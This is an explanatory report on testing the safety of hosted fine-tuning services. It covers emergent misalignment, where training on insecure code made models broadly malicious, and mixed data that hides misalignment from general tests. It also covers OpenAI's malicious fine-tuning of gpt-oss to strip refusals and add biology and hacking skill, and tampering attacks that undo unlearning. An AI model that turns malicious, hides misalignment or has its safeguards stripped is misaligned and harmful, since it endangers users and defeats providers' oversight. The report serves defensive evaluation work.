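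In the control experiments, models did not develop broad malice when trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a lesson on security. The researchers concluded that the assistant's apparent intent mattered more than the code itself. Models trained to answer harmful requests did not show the same broad malice, and the insecure-code models generally still refused explicit harmful requests. A harm score that counts refusals would therefore miss most of the malice in the insecure-code models.

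In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but did not find it consistently in other models. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and only two became misaligned both times. Both had more than 200 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that the original team chose its eight questions because the answers were interesting. In the original work, the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on those questions but 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

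Other data has stronger effects on smaller models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Betley and colleagues cite rates of up to 40% for bad medical advice and reckless sports tips. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues also reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the dataset, which leaves little basis for predicting whether a given customer's file will cause it.

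### Would a real customer upload such data?

Some customers train on narrow tasks, and the careless ones have bad data. A software company might upload years of its own code without knowing that it contains flaws, and a filter for hateful or violent text would probably not flag the file.

However, the experimental datasets are much worse than that. In the original one, every answer contains a flaw. According to work that Betley and colleagues review, at least 75% of the examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared, and few companies can have code that bad. Most of the datasets were also written at least partly by another language model. Models tuned on wrong answers written by people did become broadly misaligned, but they also tended to become incoherent, which a customer would probably notice. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that harmless versions of the same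 datasets don't cause comparable misalignment.

The risk shouldn't be dismissed, because a small amount of bad data can be enough to misalign a model. In the same paper, training on one selected 5% of the bad examples gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while a different 5% gave only 20%. Mixing in good data can also hide the misalignment without removing it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that models trained on such mixtures behaved well on general test questions but remained misaligned on prompts that resembled their training data. A provider that tests every finished model with the same questions could miss this, and would do better to write some of them in the format of the customer's own file.

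A test of typical jobs should therefore include these jobs as a small share of flawed files, not use them to represent ordinary customers. A more realistic design would mix controlled amounts of bad behaviour into ordinary training data, as the benchmark in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) does with two real collections of chat and instruction data.

### What do customers really run?

OpenAI counted hundreds of thousands of fine-tuned models in 2024 but did not break the count down by task, file size or type of customer. Without that information, researchers use public datasets, often because earlier researchers used them. Hossain and colleagues, for example, followed previous papers in capping three of their seven datasets at 5,000 examples, and left Alpaca at about 50,000. By contrast, OpenAI tells customers in its guide to expect improvement from 50 to 100 examples.

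The Alpaca and Dolly datasets are also odd stand-ins for customers' jobs because their makers built them to turn a raw language model into a general assistant, and a customer who pays to tune GPT-4.1 already has one. A law firm, for example, might want summaries in its house style. The datasets that damage safety most may therefore be the least like real jobs, although a company that trains a chatbot to talk in its own voice would upload something fairly similar to Alpaca or Dolly.

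T, the average harm score over real jobs, depends heavily on the share of jobs that use general data. Suppose, roughly in line with the results of Cao and colleagues, that a job with general data adds 20 points to the harm score and a single-task job adds nothing. Fine-tuning then adds 2 points to the average if 10% of customers' jobs use general data, and 12 points if 60% do. Nobody outside the providers can say whether the real share is closer to 10% or 60%.

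One way around this is to test models that people have already tuned and published. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) found about 2,700 derivatives of four popular small models on Hugging Face. A keyword filter cut these to about 1,300. A language model then checked whether each model's description stated the task, method, data and safety notes, and the researchers read the best-documented descriptions and chose a varied few models. They kept two of the four families, which left 14 models. Only 11 of these were other people's modifications, because two were the original chat models and one was a raw model from before chat training.

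Safety scores fell by an average of 4.9 points out of 100 among the Llama derivatives, or 3.1 points if the raw model is excluded. Among the Qwen derivatives, they rose by an average of 0.7 points. Individual models ranged from 14 points worse to 18 points better, and the one that improved most had also begun refusing far more harmless requests.

One model whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals lost only 1.9 points. Either the original model refused little to begin with, or the score is not very sensitive to refusals. In both cases, the small averages are less reassuring than they seem.

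Han and Takahashi say that their selection favours well-documented models and is not a random sample. They also chose to include some that people had made unsafe on purpose. Even a random sample of public models would probably differ from a provider's jobs, because a business that has trained a model on its contracts or support tickets has good reason to keep it private. People who publish models include hobbyists and researchers, who may want to show off an unusual method. Some of those methods, such as editing weights directly, aren't available to a hosted customer. The models in the main sample also had only one to two billion parameters, making them far smaller than the models that the research on emergent misalignment suggests are most at risk.

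These differences can bias the estimate in either direction. Public samples include deliberately unsafe models, which make them look worse than paying customers' jobs, but a preference for carefully documented models may make them look better. Instead of using public samples, a provider could sort a few hundred randomly chosen past jobs of its own by type and file size. It could publish the totals without revealing any customer's data.

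## How is the worst case tested, and what has been found?

OpenAI ran what is probably the most detailed public test of a fine-tuning worst case before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. To find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues did the attacker's training themselves and tested the result. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which reveals little about a model that anyone can retrain.

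### The attacker and the training

The imagined attacker understands machine learning, has a good system for reinforcement learning, can collect expert data on harmful subjects, and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. This attacker can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the original training run at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, $1 million would buy roughly a quarter of that, which is a lot for further training.

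The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them, which took only mild adjustment of the settings. Then the team tried to make the model more capable in biology and cybersecurity.

For biology, the team trained gpt-oss to use a web browser, because browsing had raised earlier models' scores on biology tests. The training data included public and private sets of biology questions, plus examples aimed at the model's weakest skill, finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. To make those examples, the team had o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models, insert errors into procedures from the internet for gpt-oss to spot.

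For cybersecurity, the model practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player has to find a hidden string, often by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program. It had a terminal, standard hacking tools and a browser that blocked sites containing the solutions.

The team compared the results with those of three open-weight models that an attacker could already download (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with those of the closed model o3. They used o3 as a reference point for the absolute level of danger because OpenAI had judged it to be below "High", the level at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

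### What the training achieved

| Biology test | What it measures | Expert baseline | Did tuned gpt-oss reach it? | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Hands-on know-how that is hard to look up | 80% | No | One point higher |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% | No | Lower |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Yes | Lower |
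| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | No | Lower |

The one-point lead over o3 may be noise. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss. In the model card, which covers the release version, o3 is the best model on Tacit Knowledge too.

Among the open models, the tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest, though rarely by much. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On these, the tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1. The team hadn't given the other models the same malicious training, so the comparison probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it is. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability already available for download, and this contributed to its decision to release the model.

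Training improved cyberattack skills even less. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. The team also tested the models on five cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to plan and carry out an attack from start to finish. Every model, including o3, scored 0% on them without hints.

Most of the model's failures had little to do with cybersecurity. It managed its time poorly, used its tools badly and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so it isn't surprising that training on a few hundred puzzles didn't fix these problems. The browser hardly helped either, and the model didn't use it in 74% of attempts.

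The team tried other ways to improve the model's performance. It trained gpt-oss on successful solutions by a precursor of o3, and it had the model propose several next steps and pick the best. None of the extra methods added more than four percentage points.

Persistence might work better. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve for the percentage of professional challenges the model would solve at least once in k attempts:

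pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)).

Here p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α accounts for the tendency of a model that fails once to fail again in the same way. With α = 1, this is the formula for independent attempts used above for hostile jobs. The fitted curve reaches 75% at 367 attempts. A well-funded group could make that many attempts while searching open-source code for flaws on its own machines, but the authors think the number would deter someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

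### How hard did OpenAI try?

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real attacker might do better. Their training data was fairly small and had gaps, with many cryptography puzzles but no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software. Their tools were basic, and other researchers had got better results by splitting the work among several models. They also didn't put back the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, though this may not matter much. The closed model o4-mini was trained on about twice as much biology text, and once the team had trained away its refusals, it scored about the same as gpt-oss.

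The evaluation organisation METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI also didn't ask METR to consider attackers with more resources, or a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the weights.

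METR got most of what it had marked as urgent, including training data closer to the ProtocolQA test, but it did not get clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but didn't disclose them. Outsiders can therefore see that the tuned gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how far either model was from the threshold for High.

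### What carries over to a hosted service

A customer of a hosted service couldn't repeat most of the gpt-oss team's work. The team used OpenAI's internal training system and let the model use a live browser or terminal during training, while customers can use only the training methods the service sells. The study therefore overstates how much dangerous capability a customer could add to a similar model.

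Training gpt-oss to imitate solved challenges did little to improve it, but gpt-oss already had long training in reasoning and tool use. A model without that training, such as GPT-4.1, may learn more from a stronger model's worked solutions.

The result for refusals carries over to hosted services much better, because published attacks on them have removed most refusals with far less effort. An attacker can also practise on an open-weight model first. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, malicious actors may be able to use such models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Someone who had perfected a dataset on gpt-oss might then need only a few hosted jobs, giving the provider fewer chances to notice.

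A provider can rerun the study within the limits it sets for customers. An internal team would start with the same kind of expert data but submit every job through the customer's interface, turning the data into example answers for supervised tuning or into prompts and a grader for reinforcement tuning. It would score each checkpoint a customer would receive, giving it the tools a customer could connect. Running the exercise with the provider's screening off and then on would show how much protection comes from the limits and how much from the screening.

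OpenAI has done part of this testing. It showed METR preliminary results from malicious fine-tuning of o4-mini, a model that customers could also pay to fine-tune with reinforcement learning. The biology scores that Wallace and colleagues published for o4-mini come from a version trained on the internal anti-refusal data, so they don't measure what a customer could have achieved.

### A ceiling from a helpful-only model

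A provider can set an upper bound on part of the worst case without running many fine-tuning jobs. Removing refusals adds no knowledge, so the provider can make one helpful-only version of the base model, which doesn't refuse requests, and measure its dangerous capabilities. The provider can then treat that score as the maximum for every job that only removes refusals, whatever training file or settings the customer uses.

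The provider may already have a helpful-only model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT agent. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only o3 in their biology comparisons as an "upper-bound proxy" for what an attacker could get out of the closed model by tricking it with prompts or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts.

Let c(a) be the dangerous-capability score of the model that job a produces, c(H) the score of the helpful-only version, and g(a) whatever the job teaches. Then

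c(a) ≤ c(H) + g(a),

and g(a) is zero for a job that only removes refusals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider considers a score of 60 unacceptable. The helpful-only model scores 45, and the strongest capability job its staff can devise within the limits adds 6. That makes 51, leaving a safety margin of 9 points for anything the staff missed. If the helpful-only model had scored 65, the provider wouldn't need to estimate g(a), because removing the refusals would be enough to cross the line.

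The gpt-oss results suggest that testing a helpful-only version with a good browser can come fairly close to testing a model that has had the full training. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the lost refusals and the browser, so the simpler test would probably have produced much the same results.

The ceiling fails if the provider assumes g(a) is zero when it is actually large. A customer with rare expert data might teach the model something nobody at the provider thought to try, especially in a subject the base model has had little training in.

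Testing a helpful-only model also fails to reveal harmful tendencies, because it shows what a model can do when asked, not what it might do unprompted. In the emergent misalignment experiments, training on insecure code made models broadly malicious, but training them to answer harmful requests didn't. A helpful-only model could therefore look harmless even though a permitted job would produce a malicious one. To find such jobs, a tester has to train on the kinds of data known to cause malicious behavior.

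A less obvious failure can occur because some developers use unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. A helpful-only version of such a model would answer questions about hazardous biology but get them wrong. If ordinary fine-tuning could restore the knowledge, the test would greatly underestimate the worst case.

Fine-tuning can very quickly restore knowledge that unlearning has suppressed. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tried to recover it. They used five attacks that work through prompts and six that tamper with the model itself, four of them by altering its weights. The figures below show the percentage of multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly, for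 four of the unlearning methods. The original model scored 70%, and guessing would give about 25%.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

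The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 updates and 128 examples. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single update on 64 examples recovered more than 25 points. Tamper attack resistance resisted the attacks best but left the model barely fluent. A provider that relies on unlearning should build its helpful-only model from the version before unlearning, or fine-tune it briefly on related material and test again.

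### Why every result is a lower bound

Someone who had tested representation rerouting only with prompts would have wrongly reported that the dangerous knowledge was gone. Their measurements would have been accurate, but prompts were the wrong way to look for it. Every worst-case test risks missing what it is meant to find because the tester chose the wrong method.

The harm score depends on the job and also on the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and number of attempts the tester uses to draw out what the tuned model can do. If h(a, e) is the score of job a under elicitation e, then

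max h(a, e) over everything tried ≤ max h(a, e) over everything possible.

The highest score found in testing is a lower bound on the true worst case. More searching can raise that score but never lower it, so a high score proves that a danger exists, while a low score may only mean that nobody has found it. OpenAI acknowledges this in the gpt-oss model card, where it describes its capture-the-flag scores as probable "lower bounds on model capability".

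Che and colleagues looked for a tighter bound on a model's worst-case behavior. They tested 65 unlearned models, and on 64 of them the better of two types of fine-tuning attack matched or beat the best prompt attack. Short fine-tuning runs are therefore a reasonably cautious way to estimate what prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet could do. They also needed less computation than the strongest prompt attacks.

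As a check, the researchers tried a private prompt attack from the UK's AI Security Institute that most of the team could not access. Fine-tuning, their most cautious method, matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models, but the private attack did better on the other five. All 65 models came from one small base model, so the figures could be quite different for the models that providers sell.

Sixteen updates is a very short run, and defences against malicious tuning erode under continued training. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why. So where customers can chain hosted jobs, a tester should run the longest chain the service allows before calling a defence sound. The same paper counts an attack as a success only if the model keeps its general capability. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for this kind of test, also scores general capability alongside harmfulness.

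How testers elicit a model's abilities can matter as much as which fine-tuning job they choose. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, by the AI Security Institute, describes techniques such as giving a model a command line, generating many answers and keeping the best, or having several copies criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power would have. A tester who fine-tunes carefully but then asks the model plain questions could miss a gain of that size. In 2026 the institute also reported that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use during a test changes its measured capability.

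In its protocol, the institute asks researchers to set a proper baseline, run a pilot, keep test questions out of the training data, and record the methods that failed as well as those that worked. It also suggests matching the elicitation to a particular attacker's skills, expertise and computing resources, so a provider worried about lone fraudsters can limit its tests to what one person could do.

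Measured scores can also be too high, so the lower bound holds only if the scoring is sound. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns that elicitation may overfit, making the model better at the test but not at the task. METR found a simpler error in the gpt-oss work, where an early version of ProtocolQA overestimated performance and OpenAI had to rerun every model.

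A tester can't prove that a search was thorough but can plot the score against the effort. In the gpt-oss study, taking a majority vote among many answers didn't raise the biology scores, which is some evidence that the easy gains had run out there. On the professional hacking challenges, scores kept rising with more attempts. The hacking result is therefore a looser bound on the worst case than the biology result, at least for this kind of effort.

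### From a score to harm

A dangerous-capability score measures what a model can do on a test, but harm also depends on what a person can do with the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly. The study gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. Together, their tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half the participants had internet access, and the other half also had the leading models of mid-2025, including o3, with the separate filters that block dangerous answers switched off.

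Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without it, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

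The effect was smaller than the models' test scores would have suggested. Experts and forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would complete the core tasks. Participants struggled to get accurate answers from the models, which often gave wrong genetic sequences, and both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource. A provider that treats a high biology score as a direct measure of what a novice could achieve is therefore likely to overestimate the danger from novices.

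The trial is weak evidence that AI gives no help, because so few people finished that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that little can be learned from it about a worst case. Nobody had fine-tuned the models, the participants had only four hours of training in using them, and newer systems make fewer of the errors that held people back. The trial also didn't include a trained biologist using a model tuned on expert data.

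### What has changed since August 2025

The reassuring parts of the gpt-oss study are much less reassuring now. The study cited o3 as a strong model that was still below High, although OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology a month earlier. By February 2026, as *TamperBench* notes, leading developers of closed models were warning that their models might be crossing dangerous thresholds, with open models only several months behind. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now beat its PhD-level baseline on open-ended biology and chemistry questions by up to 60%.

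The cybersecurity result went out of date even faster. In August 2025, no model could finish a small simulated attack without hints. By May 2026, the institute had found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network in much less than the 20 hours a skilled human would need, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

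These changes affect hosted tuning only if providers offer the newer models. If a provider sells tuning on a model already at the dangerous level, the helpful-only test is enough to establish that the worst case is dangerous, because a customer could reach that level with a cheap job that removes the refusals, without adding any capability. More capability training in the laboratory would then tell the provider little that it needs to know, and the provider would do better to test whether such a job can get through its checks.

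## How much of the space of possible jobs can tests cover?

The largest experiment described so far trained 138 models. A hosted service permits thousands of combinations of settings for every file a customer might upload, and the number of possible files has no practical limit. Testing a few jobs isn't enough, because similar jobs often produce models that differ in safety, and even two runs of the same job can differ.

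### Does the same job give the same result twice?

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council repeated the same fine-tuning jobs to see how much the harm score depended on chance. They tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, each cut to 14,624 examples. Each job ran five times, for five epochs each time, with a different random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the order of the training examples. The team saved a copy of the model after every epoch, which gave 150 tuned models, including those from a side experiment. They then sent each model 440 unsafe requests and measured the share it fulfilled.

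Tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but by varying amounts. After four epochs on Dolly, the Llama model scored 0.73 with one random seed and 0.82 with another. A provider that blocked models scoring above 0.8 would have allowed the first and blocked the second. Part of the gap may come from the test itself, because the models generated their answers with some randomness. Scores also varied when the team tested the same model five times, and they varied more for tuned models than for the originals.

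Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 made the tuned Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones. According to *The Instability of Safety* (2025), asking a model each question only once gives the wrong verdict on 7.6% of prompts. Verdicts flipped between refusal and compliance at a rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. If customers can choose the temperature each time they use a model, a tester should score each tuned model at more than one temperature.

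Seeds matter most in a worst-case test. Suppose a job produces a dangerous model with one seed in five. A single run has an 80% chance of missing the danger, and five runs have a 33% chance (0.8^5). It takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%. An attacker can try other seeds by resubmitting the same file, and OpenAI's service let Fraser and colleagues choose the seed for each job.

Rerunning attacks with different random seeds has already overturned claims about published defences. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined representation noising and tamper attack resistance, two defences designed to survive fine-tuning. The original test of representation noising didn't shuffle the training data, so the attack ran the same way every time. When the data was shuffled and the attack run with five seeds, the worst runs at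 two of the learning rates left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

The developers of tamper attack resistance had tested the defence against 28 attacks. When Qi, Wei and colleagues reran three of them with five seeds each, the best run of each attack recovered more than 60% accuracy on hazardous biology questions, close to the model's score before the defence was applied. The developers' published results fell within the range of the new runs, so their measurements were sound but too few.

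Using different training software and slightly changing how the learning rate rose and fell during training also made the attacks more reliable. A hosted service controls both, so a tester doesn't have to vary them. But if the provider changes its training code, earlier results may no longer hold.

### How much do the settings matter?

Learning rate and batch size can change the result more than the seed does. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly. With ordinary settings, the model gave harmful answers to 15.96% of a set of harmful prompts. With better settings and the same data, it did so for 4.62%, and its instruction-following score rose slightly. For a small Qwen model, the rate dropped from 63% to 13%. The safer settings generally made smaller or smoother changes to the weights, through a lower learning rate or larger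 batches.

Kim and colleagues conclude that poorly chosen settings cause much of the damage that others had blamed on fine-tuning itself. Their results on a harder test weaken this conclusion. On prompts written to trick a model into misbehaving, the better settings only reduced the Llama model's harmful answers from 57.5% to 48.9%.

Customers may have good reason to choose the riskier settings. *DataRx* (2026) reports that raising the learning rate tenfold made three models lose substantially more of their safety on most tasks, but also generally made them more accurate at the customer's task. These were all single-task jobs, the kind that did little harm in the experiments by Cao and colleagues. *DataRx* suggests that earlier studies may have underestimated the risk because they used cautious learning rates and models that were safer to begin with. The law firm's contract-summary job is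 therefore less clearly safe if the firm raises the learning rate to get better summaries.

Studies agree less about the effect of epochs. In the experiments by Fraser and colleagues, harm rose or stayed high as training continued. In a follow-up from the same research council, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models on five datasets with four adapter settings and scored them after each of five epochs. Safety generally fell in the first two epochs but then recovered. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they started, and only the smallest model ended more harmful on average.

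The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues found that harm stayed high at a high learning rate however long they trained, but fell from 15.6% to 8.6% at a lower rate. A tester who varied only the number of epochs could reach either conclusion, depending on the learning rate.

Some high harm scores are errors. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tuned models on multiple-choice questions, and some of the models then answered safety questions with a single letter. The automatic judge rated many of these meaningless answers unsafe. A search for the highest harm score would tend to select such broken models, so testers need to check that the answers make sense.

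### Choosing among 2,880 combinations

Suppose a service offers three base models, three training methods, four epoch settings, four learning rates, four batch sizes and five dataset sizes. That makes

3 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 2,880 combinations

before anyone chooses a seed or decides what the data contains. Five seeds for each would make 14,400 runs. If customers can chain two jobs, there are about 2.8 million sequences. Even this grid is coarse, since it includes only 16 of the 12,800 combinations of epochs and batch size that OpenAI permits.

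A tester could run the whole grid or choose from it in several ways. The table assumes one dataset for each size and one seed.

| Approach | Runs | What a clean result supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 2,880 | No listed combination is harmful with this data and seed | Values between the listed ones, other seeds and other data |
| Corners | 144 | No combination is harmful, provided that harm only rises or only falls along each numerical setting | A peak at middle values |
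| Pairwise covering array | At least 20 | No two choices are enough on their own to cause harm | Harm that needs three particular choices |
| Space-filling sample | 59, for example | No large region of settings is likely to be harmful | A small harmful region |
| Adaptive search | 360, at 40 per model and method | A deliberate search found nothing harmful | Anything the search didn't reach, and how common harm is |

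A provider can cut the full grid from 2,880 runs to 720 by saving a copy of the model at each of the four epoch settings during one long run, instead of running each setting separately. The saved copies only approximate shorter jobs if the learning rate schedule depends on the job's length, because the third epoch of a long job then differs from the third epoch of a short one.

Testing the corners means running only the lowest and highest value of each numerical setting. Four settings give 16 corners, or 144 across nine pairings of base model and method. Circuit designers use a similar method. It works here only if harm only rises or only falls as each setting increases. But *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that harm peaked at intermediate values of both dataset size and batch size, which corner tests would miss.

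Extreme settings can also ruin a model. When *TamperBench* searched for the highest harm score without limiting lost capability, one model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. The most dangerous model that still works may come from less extreme settings.

A pairwise covering array is a list of runs in which every pair of choices for two different settings appears at least once. In this example there are 219 such pairs, and one run covers 15 of them. The array needs at least 20 runs because the five dataset sizes and four learning rates form 20 pairs, and each run can cover only one of those. Software testers use these arrays on the assumption that one or two particular conditions are enough to trigger most faults.

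Epochs and learning rate seem to interact in this way, so the method has some basis here. But 20 runs can cover at most 400 of the 1,105 possible combinations of three choices, and covering them all would take at least 80 runs. Many pairs also appear only once in a small array, so the tester will miss a harmful pair if the random seed or a mild choice elsewhere in that run hides its effect.

Space-filling designs spread the test runs as evenly as possible, so that no large part of the space goes untested. They suit settings that vary continuously, such as the learning rate, because the tester can fit a curve to the results and estimate the harm at values between those tested. These estimates are reliable only if harm changes smoothly.

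An adaptive search uses the result of each run to choose the next. *TamperBench* allows 40 runs for each model and attack, and keeps the most harmful result in which the model loses no more than 10% of its general capability. In the example, 40 runs for each of the nine pairings of base model and method would make 360 runs. This is probably the best of the five approaches for estimating W, the harm score of the worst permitted job. It can't estimate how common harmful jobs are, because its runs are chosen to find them. It can also get stuck in a moderately harmful area and miss a worse one, so it is sensible to start from a space-filling sample.

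The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. If all 2,880 combinations were equally harmful and each score had a typical error of 2 points, the top score would exceed the true value by about 7 points. A tester should therefore rerun the worst few jobs with new seeds and fresh questions before reporting a maximum.

An adaptive search is most useful for finding added capability and harmful tendencies, since the helpful-only ceiling already covers jobs that only remove refusals.

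### What can a clean random sample prove?

A random sample supports a statement about how common harmful jobs are, which none of the other approaches does. Suppose a fraction f of jobs produce a model that fails the safety test. The chance that n jobs drawn at random all pass is

(1 − f)^n.

If the failure rate f were 1%, a run of 300 passes would happen only about 5% of the time. A tester who sees 300 passes can therefore say with 95% confidence that f is below about 1%. After n passes and no failures, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so a tester needs about 30,000 passes in a row to show that fewer than 1 job in 10,000 fails. A single failure among the 300 jobs raises the limit to about 1.6%.

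On a service that trains 200,000 models, a failure rate of 1% would mean 2,000 unsafe models. A sample of 300 with no failures is good evidence that most customers' jobs are safe, but there could still be a fairly large number of failures across the service. The sample also doesn't show how bad each failure would be.

The limit applies only to the population that the tester sampled. Testing 300 jobs drawn from a provider's records gives a limit on the share of customers' jobs that fail. If the tester instead draws 300 combinations evenly from the grid, the limit is on the share of combinations that fail, and customers may use some combinations a thousand times more often than others. A provider could find no failures in the grid sample and still have many customers whose jobs fail, if those customers cluster on one bad combination.

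The test may also miss failures. If it detects a failing model with probability d, the limit becomes about 3/(n × d). A test that catches 80% of failing models therefore needs 375 clean jobs to support the same claim as 300 with a perfect test. This correction accounts for chance errors in scoring, but it doesn't help if the test has no questions about the harm that matters, because d is then zero.

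The same arithmetic shows how likely a random search is to find the worst settings. The chance that at least one of n draws lands in a region covering a fraction r of the space is

1 − (1 − r)^n.

With 59 random draws, a tester has a 95% chance of hitting at least one of the worst 5% of combinations, which in the example means 144 of the 2,880. Random search is attractive because this holds however many settings the service offers. But the same 59 draws give only about a 6% chance of hitting a region that covers 0.1% of the space, or about three combinations. To have a 95% chance of finding one of those three, a tester who never repeated a combination would have to run about 1,800 of the 2,880, and it would be simpler to run them all.

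Nobody knows how far W lies above the scores of the worst 5%. If harm changes gradually with the settings, finding any of the 144 is nearly as good as finding the worst, but 59 draws will probably miss the worst combinations if a few are far more dangerous than their neighbours.

### Why can't a grid cover the data?

The example includes dataset size as a setting with five values but leaves out the dataset's contents, which matter more. A tester can't list every possible dataset. A customer could choose 50 examples from a pool of only 1,000 in about 10^85 ways, and real customers write their own examples.

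A grid also relies on its values having an order. A tester who has tried one epoch and ten has some idea what three will do, because three lies between them. Training files have no such order, so testing a file of contract summaries and a file of jokes reveals little about a file of medical advice.

Datasets that look alike can have very different effects. When Kim and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on about 50,000 examples from Alpaca, the model answered 18.5% of harmful prompts. When they tuned it instead on 50,000 examples from ORCA, another collection of general requests with helpful answers, it answered 0.2%. They also compared both datasets with a set of safety examples, but even ORCA was so different from these that they doubted similarity to safety data could fully explain the gap.

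In a side experiment, Fraser and colleagues had the Llama model write its own answers to the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, then trained it on them. It ended up much less harmful than the same model trained on the original answers, even though the questions, the number of examples and the training procedure were the same.

*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the language of harmless training data also changed its effect on safety, and that the pattern varied between models. Tuning in any tested language except Irish made the small model Gemma-3-1B comply with far more unsafe requests, often twice as many as before.

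Since a tester can't cover the possible files, the practical alternative is to sample real ones. Stratified sampling makes the sample more efficient. The tester divides jobs into types, samples each type separately, and combines the results using each type's share of real jobs:

T ≈ Σ w(s) × m(s),

where w(s) is the share of jobs of type s and m(s) is the average harm score in the sample of that type. The estimate is most precise when the number of jobs tested from each type is proportional to its share multiplied by the spread of its scores. A common type with nearly identical results needs little testing, and a rare but unpredictable type needs more than its share.

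The following example uses invented numbers and a budget of 300 jobs.

| Type of data | Share of real jobs | Average harm score | Spread (standard deviation) | Jobs to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One narrow task | 80% | 1 | 2 | 101 |
| General requests | 19% | 20 | 15 | 180 |
| Characters and personas | 1% | 40 | 30 | 19 |

Here T is 5.0. The stratified sample estimates it to within about 0.5 points, while 300 jobs drawn without regard to type would estimate it to within about 1.3 points. An ordinary random sample would need about 1,600 jobs to match the stratified sample. It would also probably contain only about three persona jobs, and one such sample in twenty would contain none.

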